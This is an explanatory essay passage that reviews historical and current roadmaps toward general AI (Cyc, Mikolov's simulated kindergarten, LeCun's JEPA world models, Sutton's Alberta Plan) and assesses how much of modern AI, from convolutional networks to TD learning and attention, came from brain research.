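By the early 2020s Cyc had about 30 million statements and had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is 120 times as many statements as Lenat had estimated, for about six times the labour, though many are simple facts, which are quicker to enter than rules. His team worked quickly enough, but he had badly underestimated how much there was to enter, and Cyc never reached the point where it could take over the work by reading.

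Lenat's company, Cycorp, found some customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to search patient records for research. In 2023, the year he died, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed joining Cyc to a language model, which would supply fluent answers while Cyc checked the reasoning. Mathematicians already divide the work this way, using a language model to write a proof and a separate program to check every step, but everyday life lacks the exact rules of a proof.

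### A map without dates

Most AI researchers spent the next two decades on narrower problems. In October 2009, some who still wanted to build general intelligence met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to it. They had trouble agreeing on where to start or what order to proceed in. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore drew a map of milestones without specifying dates, a budget or a route between them. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of child development, and the other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from people around them. At the far end of both axes is a machine that could learn most paid jobs.

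The landmarks are test scenarios. The article promises seven and describes six, unless one counts the robot and virtual versions of the preschool separately.

| Scenario | What the machine must do | What machines have done |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many unfamiliar games from picture, sound and score | In 2015 one DeepMind method learned 49 Atari games, but needed separate training for each |
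| Preschool | Build with blocks, talk, play and follow lessons as a young child does | Language models can do many of the spoken tasks |
| Reading | Pass the school reading curriculum, including judging whether a book is any good | Language models pass school reading exams |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a film in words or a story as a film | AI systems can do both for short clips |
| High school | Learn beside human pupils and get on with them | Language models can do the coursework |
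| Coffee | Enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee | In 2025 robots from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens in homes new to them |

One sample task for the preschool is a classic test of whether a child understands other minds. Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the machine must predict where Sam will look for it. In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of such problems, about as many as six-year-olds do.

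Adams and his co-authors also proposed a rough measure of progress based on 14 areas of competence, from perception to social interaction. They would count a system that did well on tasks covering 25 per cent of these areas, in several scenarios, as interesting progress, 50 per cent as very substantial progress, and 90 per cent as close to the goal. Today's systems have probably passed 50 per cent, but nobody can say by how much, because the field never produced the detailed tasks and scores that Adams and his colleagues called for. The roadmap has held up well mainly because it describes what a machine should be able to do and leaves the method open.

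### A kindergarten for machines

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, all at Facebook's AI laboratory, were much more definite about method in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015). They wanted a machine that could learn new concepts through conversation as fast as a person with the same background knowledge, and they proposed to teach it in a simulated world.

The world resembles an old text adventure game. The machine, or Learner, receives a stream of bits and sends one back. A scripted Teacher sets tasks and gives a reward of 1 or −1, and a scripted Environment reports what happens when the Learner moves, looks or picks something up. The lessons come in levels:

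1. The Learner repeats characters, then words and longer strings.
2. It sends commands to the Environment, at first by rote.
3. The Teacher rewards it only if the commands have the intended effect, so it must notice when a wall is in the way.
4. It learns general terms. Told to pick an object, it has to find out that the object in front of it is a pear.
5. It carries out higher-level orders. The Teacher has it move and move again, says that this is called moving two times, and later asks for that by name.
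6. It asks the Teacher for directions, which is quicker than searching at random.
7. It learns to read ordinary text and look things up on the internet.

Mikolov and his colleagues expected that enough teaching would produce a snowball effect, in which the Learner combines old skills so freely that harder tasks need less teaching. They proposed measuring progress by how many new tasks a Learner could do in a fixed time. They also proposed a public competition.

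They had only conjectures about how to design the Learner. They thought it should have a long-term memory that stores skills as well as facts and can build new skills out of old ones. It should be able to represent any algorithm, because a weaker system can only memorize examples. It should probably also grow new units as it learned, because the way new units attach to old ones would give it a useful structure that a very large network of fixed size might lack. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a review of plans for human-level AI, found that the roadmap had no concrete suggestions for some of the elements it called critical.

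The first lessons also show how hard it is to learn from reward alone. In the sample lesson, the Learner sends random characters until it happens to send the command "I move." If it chose each of the seven characters at random from 30 symbols, it would produce the command about once in 22 billion tries. The copying drills are meant to improve those odds.

Facebook released a version of the environment in 2016, and the Czech company GoodAI used it in a competition the next year. The environment did not produce a general learner.

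### LeCun's world model

In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", a 62-page position paper that set no dates or costs. LeCun asked how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and proposed that they learn a model of the world mostly by watching it, then use the model to plan. One module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and another module scores how bad that result would be. The machine adjusts the actions until the score is low.

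The world model is the hard part. A program that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on things nobody can predict, such as the flutter of leaves. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. As the reading notes *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022) explain, it has two encoders and a predictor. The encoders turn what the machine sees now, *x*, and what it sees next, *y*, into short descriptions, and training reduces the error in predicting one description from the other:

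error = |P(E(*x*), *a*) − E(*y*)|²

Here E is the encoder (the same one for both in this simple case), P is the predictor, and *a* is any action the machine takes. Suppose the description of a rolling ball is its position and speed, (2, 3). The predictor predicts (5, 3) a second later. If that is correct, the error is 0. If the ball has jumped to position 9, the error is 16, and the machine can flag the event as strange.

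An encoder can reduce the error to zero without learning anything by describing every input as (0, 0). Researchers have used various tricks to prevent this. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun published LeJEPA, which replaces most of these tricks with one requirement, that the descriptions spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a JEPA that trains stably from raw pixels, and *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) followed within three months.

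The largest test so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, well enough to pick up and place objects in most attempts. Earlier that year, Meta's researchers had tested a previous version on pairs of videos, one of which was physically impossible. On one benchmark it identified the impossible video 98 per cent of the time, while the language models they tested did little better than chance.

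LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). Fortune (2025) reported that he was trying to raise €500 million. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion when it was less than three months old. In an article on the site of the Singapore Economic Development Board, LeCun says AMI's prototypes have "some level of common sense" and can tell when a thrown ball does something impossible, such as turning into a cube. Meta's systems already had this ability. The full 2022 design, for a system that plans at many levels at once and sets up its own world model for each task, is still a proposal.

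### The Alberta Plan

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), agrees with LeCun about world models but wants the machine to learn them from its own actions. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps for the following five to ten years, which would end between 2027 and 2032. The agent it describes learns and plans at every moment, with no separate training period and no labelled data.

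- **Steps 1 and 2** are about learning continually, first with fixed features of the input and then with features the agent invents.
- **Steps 3 to 6** extend this to predicting events and choosing actions.
- **Steps 7 to 9** add a model of the world and planning, and produce a first, weak prototype.
- **Steps 10 and 11** let the agent form its own abstractions.
- **Step 12** uses such an agent to make a person, or another agent, more capable.

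Step 1 is deliberately simple. The agent predicts a number *y* from several inputs, each with its own weight. When the right answer is *y*\*, every weight changes by the rule

*w*ᵢ → *w*ᵢ + *α*ᵢ(*y*\* − *y*)*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the input after rescaling. This is nearly the perceptron's rule, except that each weight has its own step size *α*ᵢ, which the agent also learns. Suppose that the answer is always twice the first input and that the second input is noise. Both weights start at 0, both inputs are 1, and the right answer is 2. With a step size of 0.5 for both, each weight becomes 1. The prediction for that example is now perfect, but half of the credit has gone to noise. If the second input is −1 next time, the agent predicts 0 and is wrong by 2. With step sizes of 0.9 and 0.01 the weights become 1.8 and 0.02, and the same test gives 1.78, an error of only 0.22.

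Standard methods such as Adam usually set the step sizes for large networks. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning after release, cites a 2024 study by Thomas Degris and colleagues in which Adam adapted step sizes poorly even on a simple continual-learning problem.

The abstractions in Step 10 begin with a feature that is useful to the agent. For a robot, it might be a signal that is high beside the charger. Making the signal high becomes a subtask. The robot learns a way of acting to do this and a rule for when to stop, together called an "option". It then learns to predict where the option will leave it and how much reward it will collect on the way. Going to the charger can now be one step in a plan instead of thousands of motor commands. In Step 11, called Oak, the agent keeps checking which subtasks have helped it plan and replaces the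 others.

The clearest progress has been on Step 2. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn. In an earlier version of the work, a network learned to distinguish a series of pairs of image classes, one pair after another. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, no better than a single-layer network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks learning by constantly replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones.

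The institutions have been less stable. Alphabet closed DeepMind's Alberta office in January 2023. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* (Golob, 2023) reported that a new non-profit would carry on the plan. Sutton later joined Keen Technologies, game designer John Carmack's AI company. He left in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed to found Oak Lab, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Tech Roundup* (2026). Their first result, NetworkIDBD, extends learned step sizes to neural networks. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that it found a real pattern in tests where the standard method fit noise.

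In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said he hoped to have much better continual deep learning (Step 2) in the next couple of years. Most of the ten years would have passed by then. However, the plan says researchers can start at any step, and Sutton has also worked on the last ones. NeurIPS's abstract for his 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*, calls Oak one answer to what AI lacks.

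Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current memory chips and hopes it will be possible in five to ten years. On chips from around 2010, fetching a number from memory took 640 picojoules. At that rate, reading a trillion weights once takes 640 joules, or 32 seconds at 20 watts. An agent that learns from a single stream of experience cannot spread that energy over a batch of examples, so it would need memory that uses far less energy, or a way to avoid reading most of its weights at any moment.

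### What language models overtook

Language models can now hold the conversations and do the translations that ICOT aimed for, and they can answer most of the everyday questions that Lenat's staff wrote rules for. They have also done several things that the newer roadmaps said such models could never do.

Later experiments tested the conjectures of Mikolov and colleagues fairly directly. In 2017 Baroni and Brenden Lake taught networks commands such as "walk twice" and, separately, the word "jump". On new combinations such as "jump twice", the best network was right about 1 per cent of the time, which supported the view that such networks could not combine skills. In 2022 researchers at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into parts, and it got at least 99 per cent of the commands right. The model was a large network of fixed size that had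 learned by predicting text, so it did not need to grow or receive kindergarten-style teaching.

The order of training also changed. The 2015 roadmap put reading last, after long training by reward. Developers now train language models on text first and use reward afterwards, when the model already makes sensible guesses and does not have to find a command by chance once in 22 billion tries. Mikolov and his colleagues were right that people would one day program computers by describing what they want. They were also reasonably right to expect that machines would take "years, if not decades" to compete with humans. But they used this timing to argue that it was premature to discuss whether AI would be friendly, and that advice looks worse now.

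LeCun gave his best-known example on a podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. Text evidently contains much more about the physical world than he thought. His broader point still holds, because a robot arm needs more than a description of a table to lift something off it, and the methods that work for robots do learn from video and movement.

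Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody could get PhD-level expertise out of something that has stopped learning. Language models that prove new theorems are strong evidence against this. He also said that AI had no examples of learning a model and then planning with it. DeepMind's MuZero, which Sutton's former student David Silver co-authored, did so in 2019 for Go, chess and Atari games. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions the machine discovers for itself, which is easier to defend.

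Whether machines need continual learning is still an open question. Javed concedes that Cursor updates its code-completion model from its users' behaviour, but it pools data from a great many people. Nobody can yet teach a large model something new from one person's experience, a step at a time, without risking the loss of what it has already learned. A model can store notes and retrieve them later, and its developers can release a new version every few months. Whether that is good enough probably depends on the job. Sutton argues that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* calls the "big world hypothesis". His argument is strongest for machines whose surroundings nobody has recorded, such as household robots.

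### Compared with the brain plans

| Programme | Approach | Cost | Main goal due | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Logic on parallel machines | Over $400 million | 1992 | Fast inference machines, free software |
| Strategic Computing | Expert systems, vision, speech | About $1 billion | Early 1990s | Parallel computers, speech recognition, early self-driving vehicles |
| Cyc | Common sense entered by hand | About $200 million | Mid-1990s | A very large knowledge base with a few customers |
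| Human Brain Project | Simulation of brain tissue | €607 million | 2023 | A data platform, a brain atlas, neuromorphic machines |
| MICrONS | Map and recordings of cortex | $100 million | 2021 | The map, faster ways to make maps |

Roadmaps that did not copy the brain were about as bad at meeting dates as those that did. Each of these programmes promised an ability by a certain time and missed the deadline. They did much better with work that could be scheduled because engineers already knew how to do it, such as building a parallel computer or a larger map. ICOT reached its target for inferences per second, and the MICrONS teams mapped their cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Nobody could schedule the discovery of how to make a machine understand speech or learn from one example, so it was sensible to leave most dates out of the later roadmaps.

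Money does not explain the difference between the plans either. The 1980s programmes cost about as much as the large brain projects, and rather more after adjusting for inflation. Private investors now back both kinds of plan, with a billion dollars for LeCun's company and a reported half a billion for Flourish, which studies cortical columns.

The projects differ more in their by-products. The brain projects have mostly given neuroscientists better maps and tools. Strategic Computing did more for AI, because DARPA funded several methods at once and some of its researchers could drop expert rules when statistics worked better. ICOT had committed to logic from the start, so its engineers had no alternative when logic worked less well than they had hoped.

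## How much of today's AI came from studying the brain?

The artificial neuron, the basic unit of today's AI, came from an early theory of the brain, and research on vision and animal learning led to a few influential designs. Most of what makes language models work came from elsewhere.

Longer lists of links between brain science and AI are easy to find. Stanford's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* gives 13 examples of exchange between the two fields. Such lists tend to mix different kinds of link. Some are direct borrowings, where the inventors set out to copy a particular finding, and some are loose ones, where they took only a general idea or a name. In other cases, engineers already had the method when neuroscientists found something like it in the brain.

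### From a cat's cortex to AlexNet

AI's clearest direct borrowing from brain research is the convolutional network, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s. It goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They showed patterns of light to anaesthetized cats and recorded from 303 cells in the visual cortex. They classed 233 of these as "simple" cells, which fired when a bright slit or an edge lay at one place and one angle. Turning the slit by 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The other 70, the "complex" cells, also needed the right angle but tolerated changes in position. In a scheme they called "obviously tentative", Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring places, so that it fires whenever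 one of them does.

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the scheme into a program. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network in which layers of cells that detect a feature alternate with layers of cells that respond if the feature appears anywhere nearby. For example, suppose a detector slides along a row of pixels, subtracting each pixel from the one to its right. The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks an edge. The next layer takes the largest value in each group of three, which gives 1, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the detector gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, but the next layer still gives 1, 0. Repeating the two steps lets later layers detect larger shapes and tolerate larger shifts.

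Sliding one detector across the whole image requires many cells with identical connections. Fukushima therefore copied every change in one cell's synapses to all the other cells that detected the same feature. He admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses did this. He also assumed that the hierarchy continued well beyond the cells Hubel and Wiesel had described, and he acknowledged experiments that contradicted their scheme even for the cells they had described.

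Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept this layout but trained it with backpropagation on labelled digits, mostly from US mail. Fukushima's network had learned without labels. Le Cun and colleagues used identical detectors for statistical reasons. A detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, and a network with fewer numbers to learn is less likely to memorize its examples. The first layer had about 60,000 connections but only 104 different weights. The whole network had 2,578 adjustable numbers and misread 3.4 per cent of the test digits. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) reports that a descendant of this network was reading more than 10 per cent of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s.

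AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was a much larger version of the same design. In a reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report that it had 60 million adjustable numbers, about 23,000 times as many as the 1989 network, and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Its five best guesses all missed the right answer for 17 per cent of the test pictures, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier method.

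Engineers copied local detectors, tolerance for position and a stack of layers from the brain. They added the same weights at every position, backpropagation, labelled data and fast graphics processors. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the discovery of these features in the brain took decades to reach engineers because so few people knew both fields. That may explain part of the delay before the digit reader of 1989, but not the 23 years between it and AlexNet, when engineers had the design but mostly lacked large sets of labelled photographs and cheap parallel processors.

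The MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo gives the brain more credit. In *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (MIT School of Science, 2018), he writes that the breakthrough came when researchers built networks whose responses resembled those of real neurons. But AlexNet's designers trained it to label photographs, not to match recordings of neurons. Neuroscientists, including DiCarlo, found the resemblance in networks that had learned to recognize objects.

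### Reward, prediction and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, trains a program to predict how much reward is coming. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the early 1980s, partly from psychologists' experiments on animals. In one, a rat learns that a light means food. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light. The rat learns nothing about the sound, apparently because it already expects food when it sees the light and so has no surprise to learn from.

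Earlier theories of this effect treated each trial as a single event. TD learning works from moment to moment. Let *V*(*t*) be the program's estimate of all the reward still to come at time *t*, and *r*(*t*) the reward it gets at that time. The error is

*δ*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t*+1) − *V*(*t*)

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The program doesn't have to wait for the reward to find out that it was wrong, because a change in its own prediction is already informative. In the version that neuroscientists first compared with the brain, each moment after a cue has its own weight, which after each trial changes by

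*w*ᵢ → *w*ᵢ + *α* Σ *x*ᵢ(*t*)*δ*(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 when *i* steps have passed since the cue and 0 otherwise, *α* is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the trial.

Suppose that a light comes on, there is a pause, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Set *α* and *γ* to 1 and start with no predictions. The errors are:

| Trial | Before the light | Light | Pause | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
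| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A later trial with no juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The program can only compute each error one step later, so the error in the first column occurs when the light comes on. The error stays there because nothing predicts the light.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much the same way. Before training, most of these neurons fired a short burst when a monkey got juice. After several days in which a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Read Montague recalled that journals rejected an earlier paper on the primate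 work seven times before it came out in 1996.

Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, say that TD learning was developed for computer science, while Schultz and colleagues say that data on animal behaviour inspired it. Both are partly right, and neither account makes it a product of brain research. It was borrowed directly from psychology, and its match with dopamine was found later. By 1995 Gerald Tesauro had already used TD learning to build an expert backgammon program. The match with dopamine is also incomplete, since Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain labels each moment after the light, and they wrote that virtually nothing was known about how it would do so.

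More recently, researchers have applied an idea from AI to the brain. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes "distributional" reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the range of possible rewards instead of only their average. Deep-learning researchers popularized the method, and in 2020 a team proposed that dopamine neurons use it too.

### Replay, attention and backpropagation

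DeepMind's Atari-playing program stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly alike, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned before. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory directly inspired the technique. In those theories, the hippocampus stores an event after one exposure and replays it during rest, so that the cortex can learn it gradually. Neuroscience may well have encouraged DeepMind to use experience replay, but Long-Ji Lin at Carnegie Mellon had introduced it for simulated robots by 1992, three years before the best-known version of the memory theory.

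DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, is more plausibly a direct borrowing. When mice learn a task, some of the synapses that grow stay enlarged for months, and erasing that growth makes the mice forget the task. DeepMind's method similarly identifies the weights that mattered most for an old task and makes them harder to change, as if each were on a spring. It has not become a standard way to train leading models.

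Attention in AI has a looser link to brain research. The brain's visual system concentrates on a few places in turn, and Hassabis and colleagues cite early networks that similarly took "glimpses" of an image. The attention used in language models derives from a method that Dzmitry Bahdanau and others devised for translation in 2014. Bahdanau later recalled getting the idea from how his eyes moved between two texts when he did translation exercises at school, and said that Yoshua Bengio suggested the name.

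In the modern form, each word has a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all of them lists of numbers that the network computes. The weight that one word gives to word *j* is

weight of *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ)

leaving out a scaling factor. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", suppose that the query for "it" scores 2 against the key for "cup" and 0 against the key for "table". Ignoring the other words, "cup" gets a weight of 0.88 and "table" gets 0.12, so what the network adds to "it" comes mostly from the value for "cup". The network does this for every word at once and repeats it in dozens of layers. Human attention, which is valuable because it leaves most things out, has little in common with this beyond the name.

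Backpropagation has no agreed counterpart in the brain. It is an application of the chain rule of calculus, and control engineers used closely related methods in the early 1960s. A network with two connections in a row shows why neuroscientists find it implausible. The input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, so the output is 6. Suppose that the correct output is 5, and that training reduces half the squared error. The error grows at these rates as each weight increases:

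- second weight: (6 − 5) × 2 = 2
- first weight: (6 − 5) × 3 = 3

The 3 in the second line is the other weight. To adjust correctly, the first synapse would need information about the strength of a synapse further along, as well as the error at the output. As far as anyone knows, a real synapse uses only what is physically available to it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins and chemicals that signal reward.

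In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network can still learn if the error travels back through fixed random weights. In the example, a random weight of 1 instead of 3 would change the first weight too little, but in the right direction. A random weight of −1 would at first push it the wrong way, but over many examples the forward weights tend to adjust until the feedback becomes useful. Other researchers have found networks that approximate backpropagation with purely local changes. But in 2018 a team that included Lillicrap and Geoffrey Hinton reported that such methods did much worse than backpropagation on large sets of photographs. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, still lists as an open question how the brain could do backpropagation.

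| Method | Link to research on brains and animals | Use in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | Direct, from the 1943 theory | Everywhere |
| Convolutional networks | Direct for the layout, none for the training | Little |
| TD learning | Direct from psychology; dopamine came later | In some reward training |
| Experience replay | After the fact | Little |
| Attention | Loose | Central |
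| Backpropagation | None agreed | Central |

### What built the language models

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, also for translation. Earlier language networks read one word at a time and carried a summary forward, roughly as a listener has to. Each step had to wait for the one before it, so training was slow. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage together and relates them by attention, which makes full use of a graphics processor. The transformer became the most successful design in AI, although it is less like a brain than the networks it replaced. Zador and colleagues point out that it lacks recurrence, the loops found throughout the brain that carry activity back into the same circuits.

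A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text. If it gives the correct fragment a probability *p*, its error is −log₂ *p*, which is 2 bits for a probability of a quarter and 1 bit for a half. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the average error falls smoothly as the computing used for training increases, by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase. Hawkins had argued that brains learn by prediction too, but his theory did not imply such a curve. Developers could use the curve to estimate how much lower a larger model's error would be before they paid for it.

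A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so developers then train it with rewards. At first, people compared pairs of answers, and a second network learned their preferences and supplied the reward. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers now also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

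Animal psychology has its clearest influence on current AI systems in reinforcement learning, though even there engineers have dropped parts of it. Some methods keep a learned prediction of reward, as TD learning does. A method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 drops the prediction and compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several attempts at the same problem.

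### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on this kind of history, that general methods that can use far more computing eventually overtake programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, so they build what they know into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls. In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that scale best.

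Sutton's examples are games, speech and vision. A program using deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, while most researchers were trying to capture how people understand the game, and much the same happened in Go twenty years later. In a DARPA speech competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers discarded hand-designed features, and modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

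That exception is awkward for Sutton's argument, because convolution came from research on the cat's brain. But the exception may not last. In 2020 a Google team cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer with almost no built-in assumptions about images. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, and better when trained on 300 million. The convolutional networks' built-in structure had made up for a lack of data, as Sutton would have predicted.

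In the essay, Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, and wants researchers to build in only the methods that discover such things. People often cite the essay against all brain-inspired AI, but his argument allows a general learning rule taken from the cortex. It applies to Albus's columns full of records about objects, but hardly at all to Smith's search for a rule that changes synapses.

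Sutton also chose four successes that support his argument and did not look for cases where human insight remained useful. Language models are an ambiguous case because they use general methods and enormous amounts of computing, but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from the writing they are trained on. Sutton himself has doubted that they are a good example of his lesson.

### The case for going back to the brain

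In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" for closing the gap between machines and people in grasping physics intuitively, learning from few examples, carrying knowledge from one task to another, and planning. They acknowledged that neuroscience had rarely given engineers a complete solution they could simply re-use, and had more often suggested good questions and first hints. The history of convolutional networks supports this modest claim.

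DiCarlo went further the next year and called reverse engineering the brain a potentially "faster and safer route" to real AI than engineering that ignores it. Like Hassabis and colleagues, he argued that studying the brain narrows the search for algorithms. His essay gives no evidence that the result would be safer.

The most detailed programme is the 2022 NeuroAI paper, whose 27 authors include Bengio, LeCun and Hawkins. It proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, must behave so much like the real one that nobody can tell them apart. Each species would have its own test, such as building a dam for a beaver or jumping through trees for a squirrel. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, using existing recordings of each animal's movements and brain activity.

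The test rests on an evolutionary argument. Animals have been refining their control of movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is very recent. Zador and colleagues infer that matching an animal's senses and movements is most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. They also have a good reply to the objection that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Aeroplanes don't have to fly through a forest and land on a branch, and an engineer building a machine to do that would study birds closely.

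### The forecasts in late 2026

DiCarlo wrote in 2018 that no artificial system could navigate new situations, use language to communicate, create mathematics, or write poetry to express how it feels. ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of the first ability, because it consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, so the software around a model still matters a good deal.

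The change has been larger in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came in November. None of these systems came from reverse-engineering the brain in the sense DiCarlo meant.

The NeuroAI paper's forecast about the order of progress has also failed so far. The paper predicted that general AI would grow out of animal-like skills, but machines were proving famous theorems before any of them could convincingly behave like a mouse. Language models have even begun to acquire some animal-like skills. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave general-purpose models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks, and reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that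 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a system that nobody designed to control robots, but it is still far less reliable than an animal.

No machine has yet passed the embodied Turing test. The closest attempt at a mammal is probably a virtual rat that Harvard and DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. They trained a network to move a simulated skeleton as real rats had moved, and the network's activity predicted activity in the rats' brains better than the movements alone did. But the virtual rat only imitates recorded movements and does not look for food or build a nest.

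Hassabis and colleagues' forecast is harder to score because "indispensable" is vague. Machines have made great progress on every ability the researchers listed, mostly through larger models, more data and reward training. Neuroscience has not been necessary for that progress so far. It could still prove important for robots and for learning over a lifetime, where progress has been slower.

### What the brain still does with less

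The best remaining argument for studying the brain is that people learn from far less data than AI systems do. By a common estimate, a child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text, equivalent to about 11 trillion words, or roughly 100,000 times as many. Similarly, according to the Stanford essay, a person would have to play 450 games of Go a day for 30 years to get as much practice as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero.

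LeCun objects that a count of words leaves out what children see. If each of the two million or so fibres in the optic nerves carried only one byte a second, a four-year-old who had been awake for 16,000 hours would have received about 10¹⁴ bytes, more than the roughly 6 × 10¹³ bytes in Llama's training text. So children's advantage may be that they learn language from very few words, not that they learn from less information overall. But sight cannot be the whole explanation, because children born blind also learn to talk.

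Zador (2019) offers another explanation in *A critique of pure learning*, which is that animals are born with much of what they need. Listing the target of every synapse in a human brain would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, but the genome holds only about 6 × 10⁹, so it has to contain compact rules for wiring. Zador thinks these rules give an animal a highly structured brain that learns fast. Byrnes concludes from the same limit that most of the cortex must begin nearly blank. They can both be partly right, since Zador is mainly explaining animal behaviour and Byrnes is explaining adult human knowledge. Either way, a person inherits far less information than a model gets from its developer, since Llama's weights take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome.

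Training Llama took thousands of times as much energy as a brain uses while growing up, but unlike a brain, the trained model can be copied to serve any number of people. If 100 million people shared it, each person's share of the training energy would be about 220 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 11 hours. The brain's much lower energy use per learner therefore matters most for machines that each have to learn separately.

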